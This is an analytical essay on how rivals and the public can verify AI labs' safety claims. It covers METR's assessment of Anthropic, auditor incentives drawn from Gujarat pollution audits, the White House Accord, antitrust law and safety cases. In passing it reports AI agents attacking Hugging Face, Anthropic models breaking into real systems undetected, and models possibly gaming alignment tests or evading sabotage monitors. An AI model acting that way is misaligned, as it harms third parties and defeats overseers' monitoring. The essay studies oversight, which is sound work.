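Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

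Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". In a post that AP reported and Brinsa describes, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

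Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a competitor could use a detailed account of what had sped up its research. But Anthropic would need to convince the same companies from which it withheld the evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggested giving the full report to the lab's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while everyone else reads a redacted one. A regulator could then check the reasoning, but a rival still couldn't. Outsiders also can't repeat an analysis without its data, and EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said repeatable tests matter as well as access.

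A rival has only METR's word, so the value of METR's approval depends on how much the rival trusts METR. Suppose a sound evaluator would clear 90% of careful labs and 10% of careless ones, which gives its approval a strength of 9. If the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that METR would clear any lab, because labs can fool it or its staff are too friendly with them, the strength drops to about 3.3. At a 50% chance, the strength is only 1.7, too low to move an undecided rival past the threshold of 2.

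### Speed is not safety effort

Even a reader who trusts METR completely learns little from the assessment about how careful Anthropic is, because a lab could double its pace with excellent safeguards or with none. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, information about a competitor's capability can make a hostile race more dangerous.

The assessment is relevant to one way of cutting corners, though. Labs tie some safeguards to capability thresholds, so a lab that underestimates how much AI is speeding up its research can put off new precautions while appearing to follow its own rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning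 threshold.

Rivals would have learned more from the original plan, which included a check of how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Yet Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had presented compute allocation as one of the measures that embedded evaluators would monitor.

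A lab might drop such a check for harmless reasons. For instance, the split is hard to define when the same experiment serves both purposes. But a lab that gave its safety teams too little compute could also have dropped the check. As long as the lab can choose which checks go ahead, their results are weaker evidence.

Some of METR's shorter projects bear more directly on safety effort. METR's *Updates* lists a March 2026 exercise in which one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research also found gaps. OpenAI says it has patched the gaps that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

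These exercises show that the monitors exist and how well they withstand a skilled attacker. The attack on Hugging Face showed that the exercises do not establish whether the monitors cover everything they should.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worried in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" went beyond what the science could support. Companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and their models may do well on alignment tests only because training taught them to game the tests.

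Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones is an exception, because an evaluator with access to internal logs could check it by comparing the dates.

### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluded that it is not. The essay appeared four days after Amodei's commitment and a month before Anthropic announced the terms for the METR team. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges' most serious objection was that an accountant with such ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also questioned METR's funding and its use of free tokens, the units in which labs sell access to their models.

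The published terms do little to address the objection about friendship. Anthropic's conditions rule out equity and dependence, but people who own no shares can still be reluctant to embarrass their friends. METR disclosed that one member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work. That disclosure is better than none, but Brundage and colleagues ask for more, including cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and auditors.

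Gyges' second complaint is that METR has too few people. It had about 35 employees, few of whom Gyges thought worked directly on evaluations, while Anthropic employs thousands. Since then METR has placed six people at Anthropic, and it had already raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, which should help it hire. It also uses AI for much of its data analysis. But half a year of one person's work produced only a rough answer to one question about one company. Checking a complete register of Anthropic's internal tests, and keeping it up to date, would take far more work.

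The third objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Bank supervisors have legal authority, and banks cannot dismiss them. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism.

A regulator wants an evaluator who can make Anthropic change its behaviour, but a rival only needs METR to see what is going on and report it. If Anthropic expelled METR, the rival would notice and could treat the expulsion like a refused audit. A bigger worry is that a lab can decline an evaluator's requests one at a time without publicly breaking with the evaluator.

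### Counting the unwelcome findings

Rivals can test METR's independence by looking at what it has published. A captured evaluator would seldom embarrass its host. Between March and November 2026 METR published at least eight evaluations, reviews and assessments of Anthropic's models or practices, and at least four contained something the company would probably have preferred not to read:

- In March METR reported new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring and security systems.
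- In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".
- In November it wrote that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.
- The assessment of research speed disclosed both the extent of the redactions and the dropped compute check.

The finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace does not belong on the list, because a company that sells AI has little commercial reason to hide it. The vulnerabilities are also a weak example, since the purpose of the exercise was to find them.

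The other three are more persuasive, but none is a finding that Anthropic broke a safety commitment. In both the May and November reviews, METR accepted that the risk was low or very low. A lab can tolerate criticism of its arguments more easily than a finding that it skipped work it had promised to do. There is also no way to count the criticisms that a friendly evaluator chose to leave out.

Still, the record should make a suspicious rival somewhat less suspicious. Take the rival that saw a 50% chance that METR would clear any lab. If an independent evaluator is three times as likely as a captured one to publish such a record, the rival should lower that chance to 25%, which raises the strength of METR's approval from 1.7 to about 2.8. The factor of three is a guess, but any factor above about 1.4 would take an undecided rival past the threshold. METR's approval would then be worth having,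 but its November assessment did not address whether Anthropic had skipped any safety work.

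## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

METR's team works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. In most industries that use outside auditors, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the best experiment on how this arrangement affects audits, conducted on inspections of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

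### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has made its more polluting factories submit a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution board. The factory chooses and pays the firm. The rules against cheating looked strict. Audit teams needed science or engineering degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

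Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a complete one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were apparently skipping measurements. The researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements unannounced. The auditors had reported airborne particles within the legal limit at 93% of factories, mostly just below it, but the engineers found 59% of factories over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

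The experiment covered 473 factories. For a random half of them, the researchers and the pollution board changed the system for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how accurate they had been.

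False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. By the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms were working under both systems at once. The same firm reported more pollution at factories assigned to it at random than at factories that had hired it, so the new system did more than attract better auditors.

These figures can be turned into a strength of evidence, if auditors passed every reading that really was within the limit.

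| | Factory chooses and pays | Random assignment, central pay, rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| **Readings really over the limit** | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| **Readings falsely reported as within it** | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| **Chance that a bad reading passes** | 65% | 14% |
| **Strength of a pass** | 1.5 | 7 |

If a rival starts out 50% confident, a pass under the old system would raise its confidence to 61%, which is below the threshold, while a pass under the new system would raise it to 88%.

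Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that honest reports changed behaviour where they were likely to bring a severe penalty. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was under 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times.

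The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the factories got all four together. Reported pollution did jump when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Two years may also be too short to see how factories and auditors would adapt. For example, the engineers who did the rechecking might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

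### What carries over to AI

An auditor who hopes for a renewed contract has a reason to be lenient, whether the audit covers waste water or a language model. AI companies are also likely to offer safeguards similar to those that failed in Gujarat, where qualifications, rotation and the threat of being struck off did not stop auditors from inventing figures.

The rechecks are much harder to copy. Two engineers who sample the same pipe should get about the same number, and the law sets a limit on it, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a lab has tested a model thoroughly enough. In the TASTE study, experienced safety researchers who judged research proposals individually agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. If a second evaluator disagreed with the first about the quality of a lab's safety work, nobody could tell whether the first had been dishonest.

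A second team can recheck other parts of an AI audit, such as whether monitors were running during a particular test, when the test started and who approved an exemption. These facts would have exposed the gap at OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face. An audit could separate such findings from its judgements, and an outside team could recheck a random sample of the findings without warning.

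Another difficulty is that there are only about half a dozen frontier labs. In Gujarat, an auditor who invented ten readings had an 89% chance that the engineers would recheck at least one. Rechecking a fifth of all lab audits would cover only about one lab a year, so it would make more sense to recheck a sample of individual findings at every lab. Random assignment also works less well when few evaluators understand the systems and each needs months to learn how a lab works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such cases, which would save time but also give evaluators longer to become friends with the lab's staff.

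One advantage of a small market is that each auditor has a reputation to protect. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that this can keep auditors honest. But Duflo and colleagues, writing after the financial crisis, warned that even very concentrated US audit markets had not kept reports reliable without a regulator.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. (The White House now lists SpaceX, another Musk company, in place of xAI.) The two-page document has four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

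- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives the reports.

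The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalties. Trump called them morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. In October the leaders of the government's AI task force warned that they would not tolerate "inadequate corrective action" by companies, but the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

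The accord had no deadlines until officials met the six companies on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's account of the agreement. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance.

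This order makes the first review a weak test. A company that hires its auditor on the last permitted day will have at most a month of audit work to show its board, and the auditor may have to work that month without finished standards. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no deadline applies to the audit itself.

The accord also leaves the choice of auditor to the lab, as Gujarat's old system left it to the factory. Suppose an auditor would pass 90% of careful labs and 30% of careless ones. A pass then has a strength of 3, because a careful lab is three times as likely to get one. If a lab can approach up to three such auditors, who judge independently, and publish only a favourable report, nearly every careful lab will get a pass, but so will 66% of careless ones. The strength falls to 1.5, even though each auditor is as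 honest as before. Rivals could correct for this if they knew how many auditors a lab had approached, but the accord does not require the lab to tell them, and the audit reports go to the lab's own board committee.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord does not specify who is qualified to do the audit, what "independent" means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two labs could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. A lab might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or keep its biggest risks outside the audit. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and would probably benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the gap is real.

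Desai's remedies include minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and outside checks on quality. These would help a reader judge an audit, but they would not remove the conflict of interest, because a lab could accept all of them and still choose and pay its auditor.

### Who else could appoint the auditor?

States, an industry body or the other labs could take over part of the choice of auditor. California legislators have proposed two ways for a state to do this. The usual models for an industry body or the other labs are the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers police one another, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants.

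| | Who appoints | Who pays | Who sees the result | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White House Accord** | The lab | The lab | A committee of the lab's board | The lab should fix the problem; no penalty |
| **California's SB 1047 (2024)** | The lab, under state rules | The lab | The attorney general in full, the public in part | The state can sue |
| **California's SB 813 (2025)** | The lab, from bodies the state has licensed | Most likely the lab | The licensed body, which reports to the state | The lab loses its certificate and some legal protection |
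| **FINRA** | FINRA, which sends its own examiners | All members, through fees | FINRA and its federal supervisor; the public sees punishments | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
| **INPO** | INPO, whose teams include staff of other operators | All operators, through dues | The operator and INPO; the nuclear regulator can read reports | Pressure from other chief executives and dearer insurance |

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted report. The attorney general could have asked for the full version. Labs would still have chosen their auditors, but the bill would have made it illegal for auditors to knowingly misrepresent what they found.

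SB 813, as its sponsor first drafted it in 2025, would have gone further by having the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. But if several licensed bodies compete for the same few labs, the most lenient may win the most business. The state could have removed the worst auditors by withdrawing their licences, but the rest would still have competed for the labs' business. To copy the part of the Gujarat reform that broke the link between leniency and business, the state would have to assign the auditor and pay it from a common fund.

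A government could also do the audit itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal for a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate models before release. It argues that because there are only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. But the centre would need enough staff. Under the proposal, it could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so an understaffed centre would be little better than none. Foreign rivals might also doubt an American agency's verdict on an American lab.

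Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI on 14 July 2026. It would be modelled on FINRA, which gets its money from the industry and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Reviews before a model's release would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of selling it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei preferred a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block releases from the first day. Altman wanted an international forum led by the United States to certify companies and countries.

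Even so, their three companies began working together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By the end of the month, the planned body was called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

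Under a body like FINRA, no lab could dismiss its examiner, and an examiner could not win a contract by being lenient towards one lab. The labs would still pay for the body together, and might all prefer easy standards. This should worry the public more than it worries a rival, because each lab wants the others to face strict examinations. Even so, a lab may accept lax examinations for everyone if that means it gets one too. Federal supervision of FINRA is meant to prevent such bargains, and a body that the labs set up alone would not have that supervision.

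Membership is a bigger problem for a rival. American stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, but no law would make a lab join a voluntary body. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). If Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers stayed out, the three founders could trust one another's examinations and still have reason to fear those developers.

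**Peer review.** The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO's teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years. INPO rates each plant and tells the operators' chief executives how their plants compare. The ratings also affect what operators pay for insurance. INPO does not publish the reports, which makes it easier for staff to speak openly.

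INPO's best-known success also shows how much it relied on the government. It had privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the federal nuclear regulator shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's leaders a scathing letter, and the top executives soon left. Criticism from peers probably carried more weight once the regulator had closed the plant.

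Peer review could work well for AI labs because a rival's engineers know where a lab could cut corners, and the rival would believe them more readily than a consultant. But labs would risk more than nuclear operators, who lost little by showing each other how they worked because they mostly sold electricity in separate regions. An OpenAI engineer inside Anthropic would see the methods that Anthropic removed from METR's report. The labs made a small start in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, as Felstead (2025) recounts in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. They tested only models that were already public, which revealed little about the care either lab took internally.

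### What antitrust law allows

Cooperation between competitors can also break American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide a market or restrict output as illegal in themselves, whatever benefits the companies claim. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

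An agreement between labs to pause development could count as a restriction of output. Felstead goes through four versions of a plan in which a dangerous test result at one lab leads the others to pause:

| How the labs come to pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone, with no agreement | Low |
| They sign a contract with one another | Considerable; a court might treat it as illegal in itself |
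| Each signs with the same auditor and promises to pause when any lab fails | Still looks like coordination, though objective tests and an independent auditor would help the defence |
| A law requires them to pause | None |

Labs therefore have more freedom to produce evidence than to agree on how to respond to it. Each can hire an auditor and publish the report. If a rival reads it and decides on its own to take more care, the two labs have not made an agreement. The report would have to leave out commercially sensitive facts, such as future prices, because sharing those can also be an offence.

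Conditional promises between competitors can carry antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a company that printed coupon inserts for newspapers. On a public call with investors, its chief executive had in effect offered to end a price war if its only competitor did the same. A lab that offers to slow down if others do is trying to prevent accidents, which is a much better reason than raising prices, but the form of the offer is similar enough to concern a cautious lawyer.

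The White House Accord does not remove the antitrust risk. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal approval from government officials does not protect companies that restrain trade. State attorneys-general and private companies can sue as well as the federal government, so a friendly administration can't rule out a lawsuit. A company could also use a standards body to harm a competitor. In 1982 the Supreme Court held a society of mechanical engineers liable after a volunteer from one company helped the society declare a competitor's boiler safety device unsafe.

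FINRA has more protection because Congress gave a federal agency authority over it. An AI standards body would probably need a similar law before it could order its members to delay a model. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination existing law permits. That December, the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

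## What does publishing a safety case prove?

A lab can publish its own safety case without an auditor or an agreement with its rivals. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain made offshore oil operators write safety cases after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The nuclear, rail and military aviation industries write them too.

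A safety case starts from a claim, for example that nobody can use a certain chatbot to make a biological weapon. The argument gives a reason to believe the claim, perhaps that a filter blocks every dangerous question. The evidence might be the results of a month of attacks on the filter. The case also depends on assumptions, for example that real attackers are no more skilled than the testers and that the filter is switched on everywhere. Large claims rest on smaller ones, each with its own evidence, so one false assumption behind a small claim can undermine every larger claim that depends on it.

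*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists the main arguments an AI developer could make: that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop the model, or that the model can be trusted not to try. It adds that developers might one day defer to the judgement of trustworthy AI advisers. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 has a similar structure, with numbered claims about what to expect based on earlier models, what tests of the model's behaviour found, and whether the model could have undermined those tests.

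### Following one claim down to its evidence

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic admitted that its filters against biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have recorded suspicious messages. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the lapse in detail.

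Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. A search of the transcripts had found no clear misuse, and most of the conversations were short. Serious help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated exchanges, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog rud.is.

| Step in the argument | Can a rival check it? |
|---|---|
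| About 133 million exchanges ran without filters | No, but a lab has little reason to exaggerate such a failure |
| An AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, searched everything people typed for harmful biology | Partly. A rival could test the same model, but not on Anthropic's transcripts |
| It flagged 1,197 transcripts, all but 62 of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming | No |
| Staff read the 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clear misuse | No |
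| Most conversations were short | No |
| Serious help with a weapon takes weeks | Yes. Outside biologists can judge this |

A rival must take most of these steps on trust, but it can check the reasoning. Anthropic's own teams produced 757 of the flagged transcripts, which leaves 378 from red-teaming. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its contractors, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. A real attacker's messages might therefore be among the transcripts that Anthropic set aside as tests. If five of the 378 came from an attacker, and staff drew their 30 from those 378, they had a 66% chance of missing all five. A rival can find this weakness without seeing any transcripts because Anthropic published the numbers.

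The chapter on misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, is harder to check. Part of its argument is that a model would have to attempt serious sabotage many times, and that Anthropic's monitors would catch at least one attempt. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) found several of the chapter's claims hard to evaluate as an outsider. Anthropic described the monitors' specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search engines and training data. The reason is sensible, but without those details a rival can't judge how easily a model could evade the monitors.

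There is also evidence against the argument. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during security tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A letter to Anthropic from the Office of US Rep. Casar (2026) notes that, by the company's own account, the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic found that incident in a review it began two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

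### How a safety case became paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people responsible had assumed an aircraft with thirty years of service was "safe anyway" and treated the safety case as a form to fill in. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the crash.

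The Nimrod had a safety case, and an independent body had approved it. Those two facts would have reassured anyone who asked for nothing more. A rival that learns only the same two facts about a lab's safety case should treat it with about as much caution as the Nimrod's deserved. In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low while the filters were still off on the contractors' platforms. The company later wrote that this report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

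Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents and a new name, "risk cases", so that writers would look for dangers instead of reasons to feel safe. Anthropic has adopted a similar name, but its August report is 186 pages long.

### What METR disputed, and what changed

QinetiQ failed because nobody there tried to find out whether the safety case was wrong. METR, whose staff now also work inside Anthropic, has been trying to find out whether Anthropic's reports are wrong since 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public would not see. In March, METR (2026) published two reviews of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, one of the original and one of a revision that Anthropic sent three weeks later. METR had read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version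 and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

The most revealing review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), traces a claim in the February report to its evidence. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because the model could not replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's tests for this had become too easy to be informative, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

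METR objected to several features of that survey:

- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have ticked the same box as sixteen who saw no chance at all.
- Five people at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic followed up with those five to clarify their answers, which could have nudged them towards lower ones.
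- The form told staff that the survey would help decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR also objected to Anthropic counting the missing answer as a "no". It expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the complaint from its updated review, but its main objections to the survey remained. METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because of its own tests, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of science.

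METR had also recommended better indicators. In August Anthropic reported results on CoBench, which measures how often a model can diagnose problems its researchers have already solved. Its strongest internal model scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%, according to thezvi. It isn't clear that METR's advice led to this. Still, it is much easier to hold a company to a score with a stated threshold than to a survey whose lowest answer covers everything from 0 to 50%.

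METR's objections improved the evidence more than they changed the conclusions. Its May review did not cover the February chapters on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic later had to correct its rating. Even if METR had reviewed them, it might not have found the gap, because the chapters did not mention the contractors' platforms. A reviewer can find a bad argument by reading, but someone usually has to inspect the systems to find a hazard the text leaves out.

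### What the other labs publish

The leading labs publish three main kinds of safety document. A safety framework states in advance which dangerous capabilities will trigger which safeguards. A system card (Google calls it a model card) describes the tests run on a particular model, usually at its release. A risk report estimates the danger from all of a lab's models at a given date, including those it uses only internally. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to publish a risk report every three to six months, as GovAI noted.

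| | What it discloses | What it withholds | How promptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Framework, system cards, risk reports, and several of its own failures | One incident in full; weaknesses in its monitors; caveats on six of the ten controls that protect its model weights | The August report was a month out of date when it appeared; the filter gap became public four months after it ended |
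| **OpenAI** | Framework, system cards, and an account of the Hugging Face attack | Non-public details from the outside investigation of that attack | It went public a day after tracing the attack to its agents, but about eight weeks after the first signs; in 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card |
| **Google DeepMind** | Framework and model cards | In 2025, some results of its tests for dangerous capabilities | The card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came about three weeks after the model's first release in 2025 |
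| **Meta** | Framework, and a report on the risks of its Code World Model | Reports on a single model leave out what the lab uses internally | It tested the model before release |

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that this model, which writes and reasons about code, adds no catastrophic risk beyond what existing AI poses. Meta released the model's weights, so a rival can repeat the tests. This claim is therefore easier to verify than almost anything in Anthropic's much longer report, but it concerns what the model can do, not how carefully Meta works.

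Anthropic has the longest entry under failures partly because it has admitted the most. The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The other labs may have had fewer failures, searched for them less thoroughly, or not disclosed them.

### Should silence count against a lab?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately gave a reason to assume the worst about those who stay silent. Imagine ten labs whose true levels of care score 10, 20, and so on up to 100. Each lab can prove its score or say nothing. If all ten are silent, rivals assume the average, which is 55, so the labs at 60 and above gain by disclosing. That leaves five silent labs with an average of 30, so those at 40 and 50 disclose. The lab at 30 follows, and then the lab at 20. In the end only the worst lab is silent, and rivals can infer that its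 score is 10.

Economists call this unraveling. If it worked among AI labs, no law would be needed to make them disclose anything, but it depends on conditions that the labs only partly meet.

**Labs must be able to prove what they disclose.** In the model, a lab can stay silent but cannot lie. Real labs can publish claims that outsiders cannot verify, including most of the steps in the filter argument. Labels such as "low" are worse, because they have no agreed meaning. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because the summary called the alignment risk "low" and a later section called it "very low". Seven weeks later, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also wrote that its arguments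 probably still supported "very low", so a rival can learn more from the incidents than from the rating.

**Disclosure must do a lab little harm.** If each lab loses 22 points by disclosing, unraveling stops halfway. The five labs from 10 to 50 stay silent, because even the lab at 50 would be left with 28 if it disclosed, which is less than the silent group's average of 30. Rivals then can't tell a middling silent lab from a terrible one. Publishing a framework does a lab little harm, but a detailed account of a security failure can help attackers, competitors and people who want to sue. Labs therefore have a legitimate reason to leave out what a rival most wants to read.

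**Readers must know what is missing.** Customers often fail to draw the right conclusion when a seller leaves information out. A 2000 study by the economist Alan Mathios found that before American law required nutrition labels, the low-fat salad dressings carried them and most of the fattier ones did not. When labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost market share, so some buyers had evidently not taken the missing label as a warning.

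Readers of safety reports have a harder task, because they often don't know that anything is missing. Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 compare a draft of the August report with the company's internal messages, documents and code. It then published the model's objection that Anthropic had removed every detail of an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave. Without that objection, outsiders would have had little idea how important the missing incident was. A lab may also be silent because it doesn't know about a problem, as apparently happened with Anthropic's filters in February, and rivals can't treat that kind of silence as evidence that the lab is hiding something.

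Asking every lab the same questions would help, because readers could then see which ones a lab had left blank. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a step towards this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which looked at the risks from AI agents they use internally. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

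### A record that can prove false

A newly published safety case is weak evidence that a lab has been careful, because a careless lab can write one too. But the lab has then made public statements that later events, former employees or its own logs may contradict. This risk is greater for a careless lab, because more of its statements are likely to be wrong.

Suppose a careful lab's main claim has a 5% chance of being shown false within a year of publication, and a careless lab's has a 30% chance. A claim that survives the year has a strength of only about 1.4. If the lab publishes a new claim each year and the risks are independent, three survivals have a combined strength of 2.5, enough to move an undecided rival past the threshold. A claim that fails has a strength of 1/6 and cuts that rival's confidence that the lab is careful from 50% to 14%. These figures assume that somebody is checking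 the claims and that they are specific enough to be shown false, unlike "the risk is low", which could survive for decades.

Anthropic's reports have already begun to work this way. In April 2026 it published its *Alignment Risk Update* on the model Mythos Preview, and three days later it clarified that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. In August it changed its February rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", and wrote that finding the filter gap made it more likely that other unknown problems existed.

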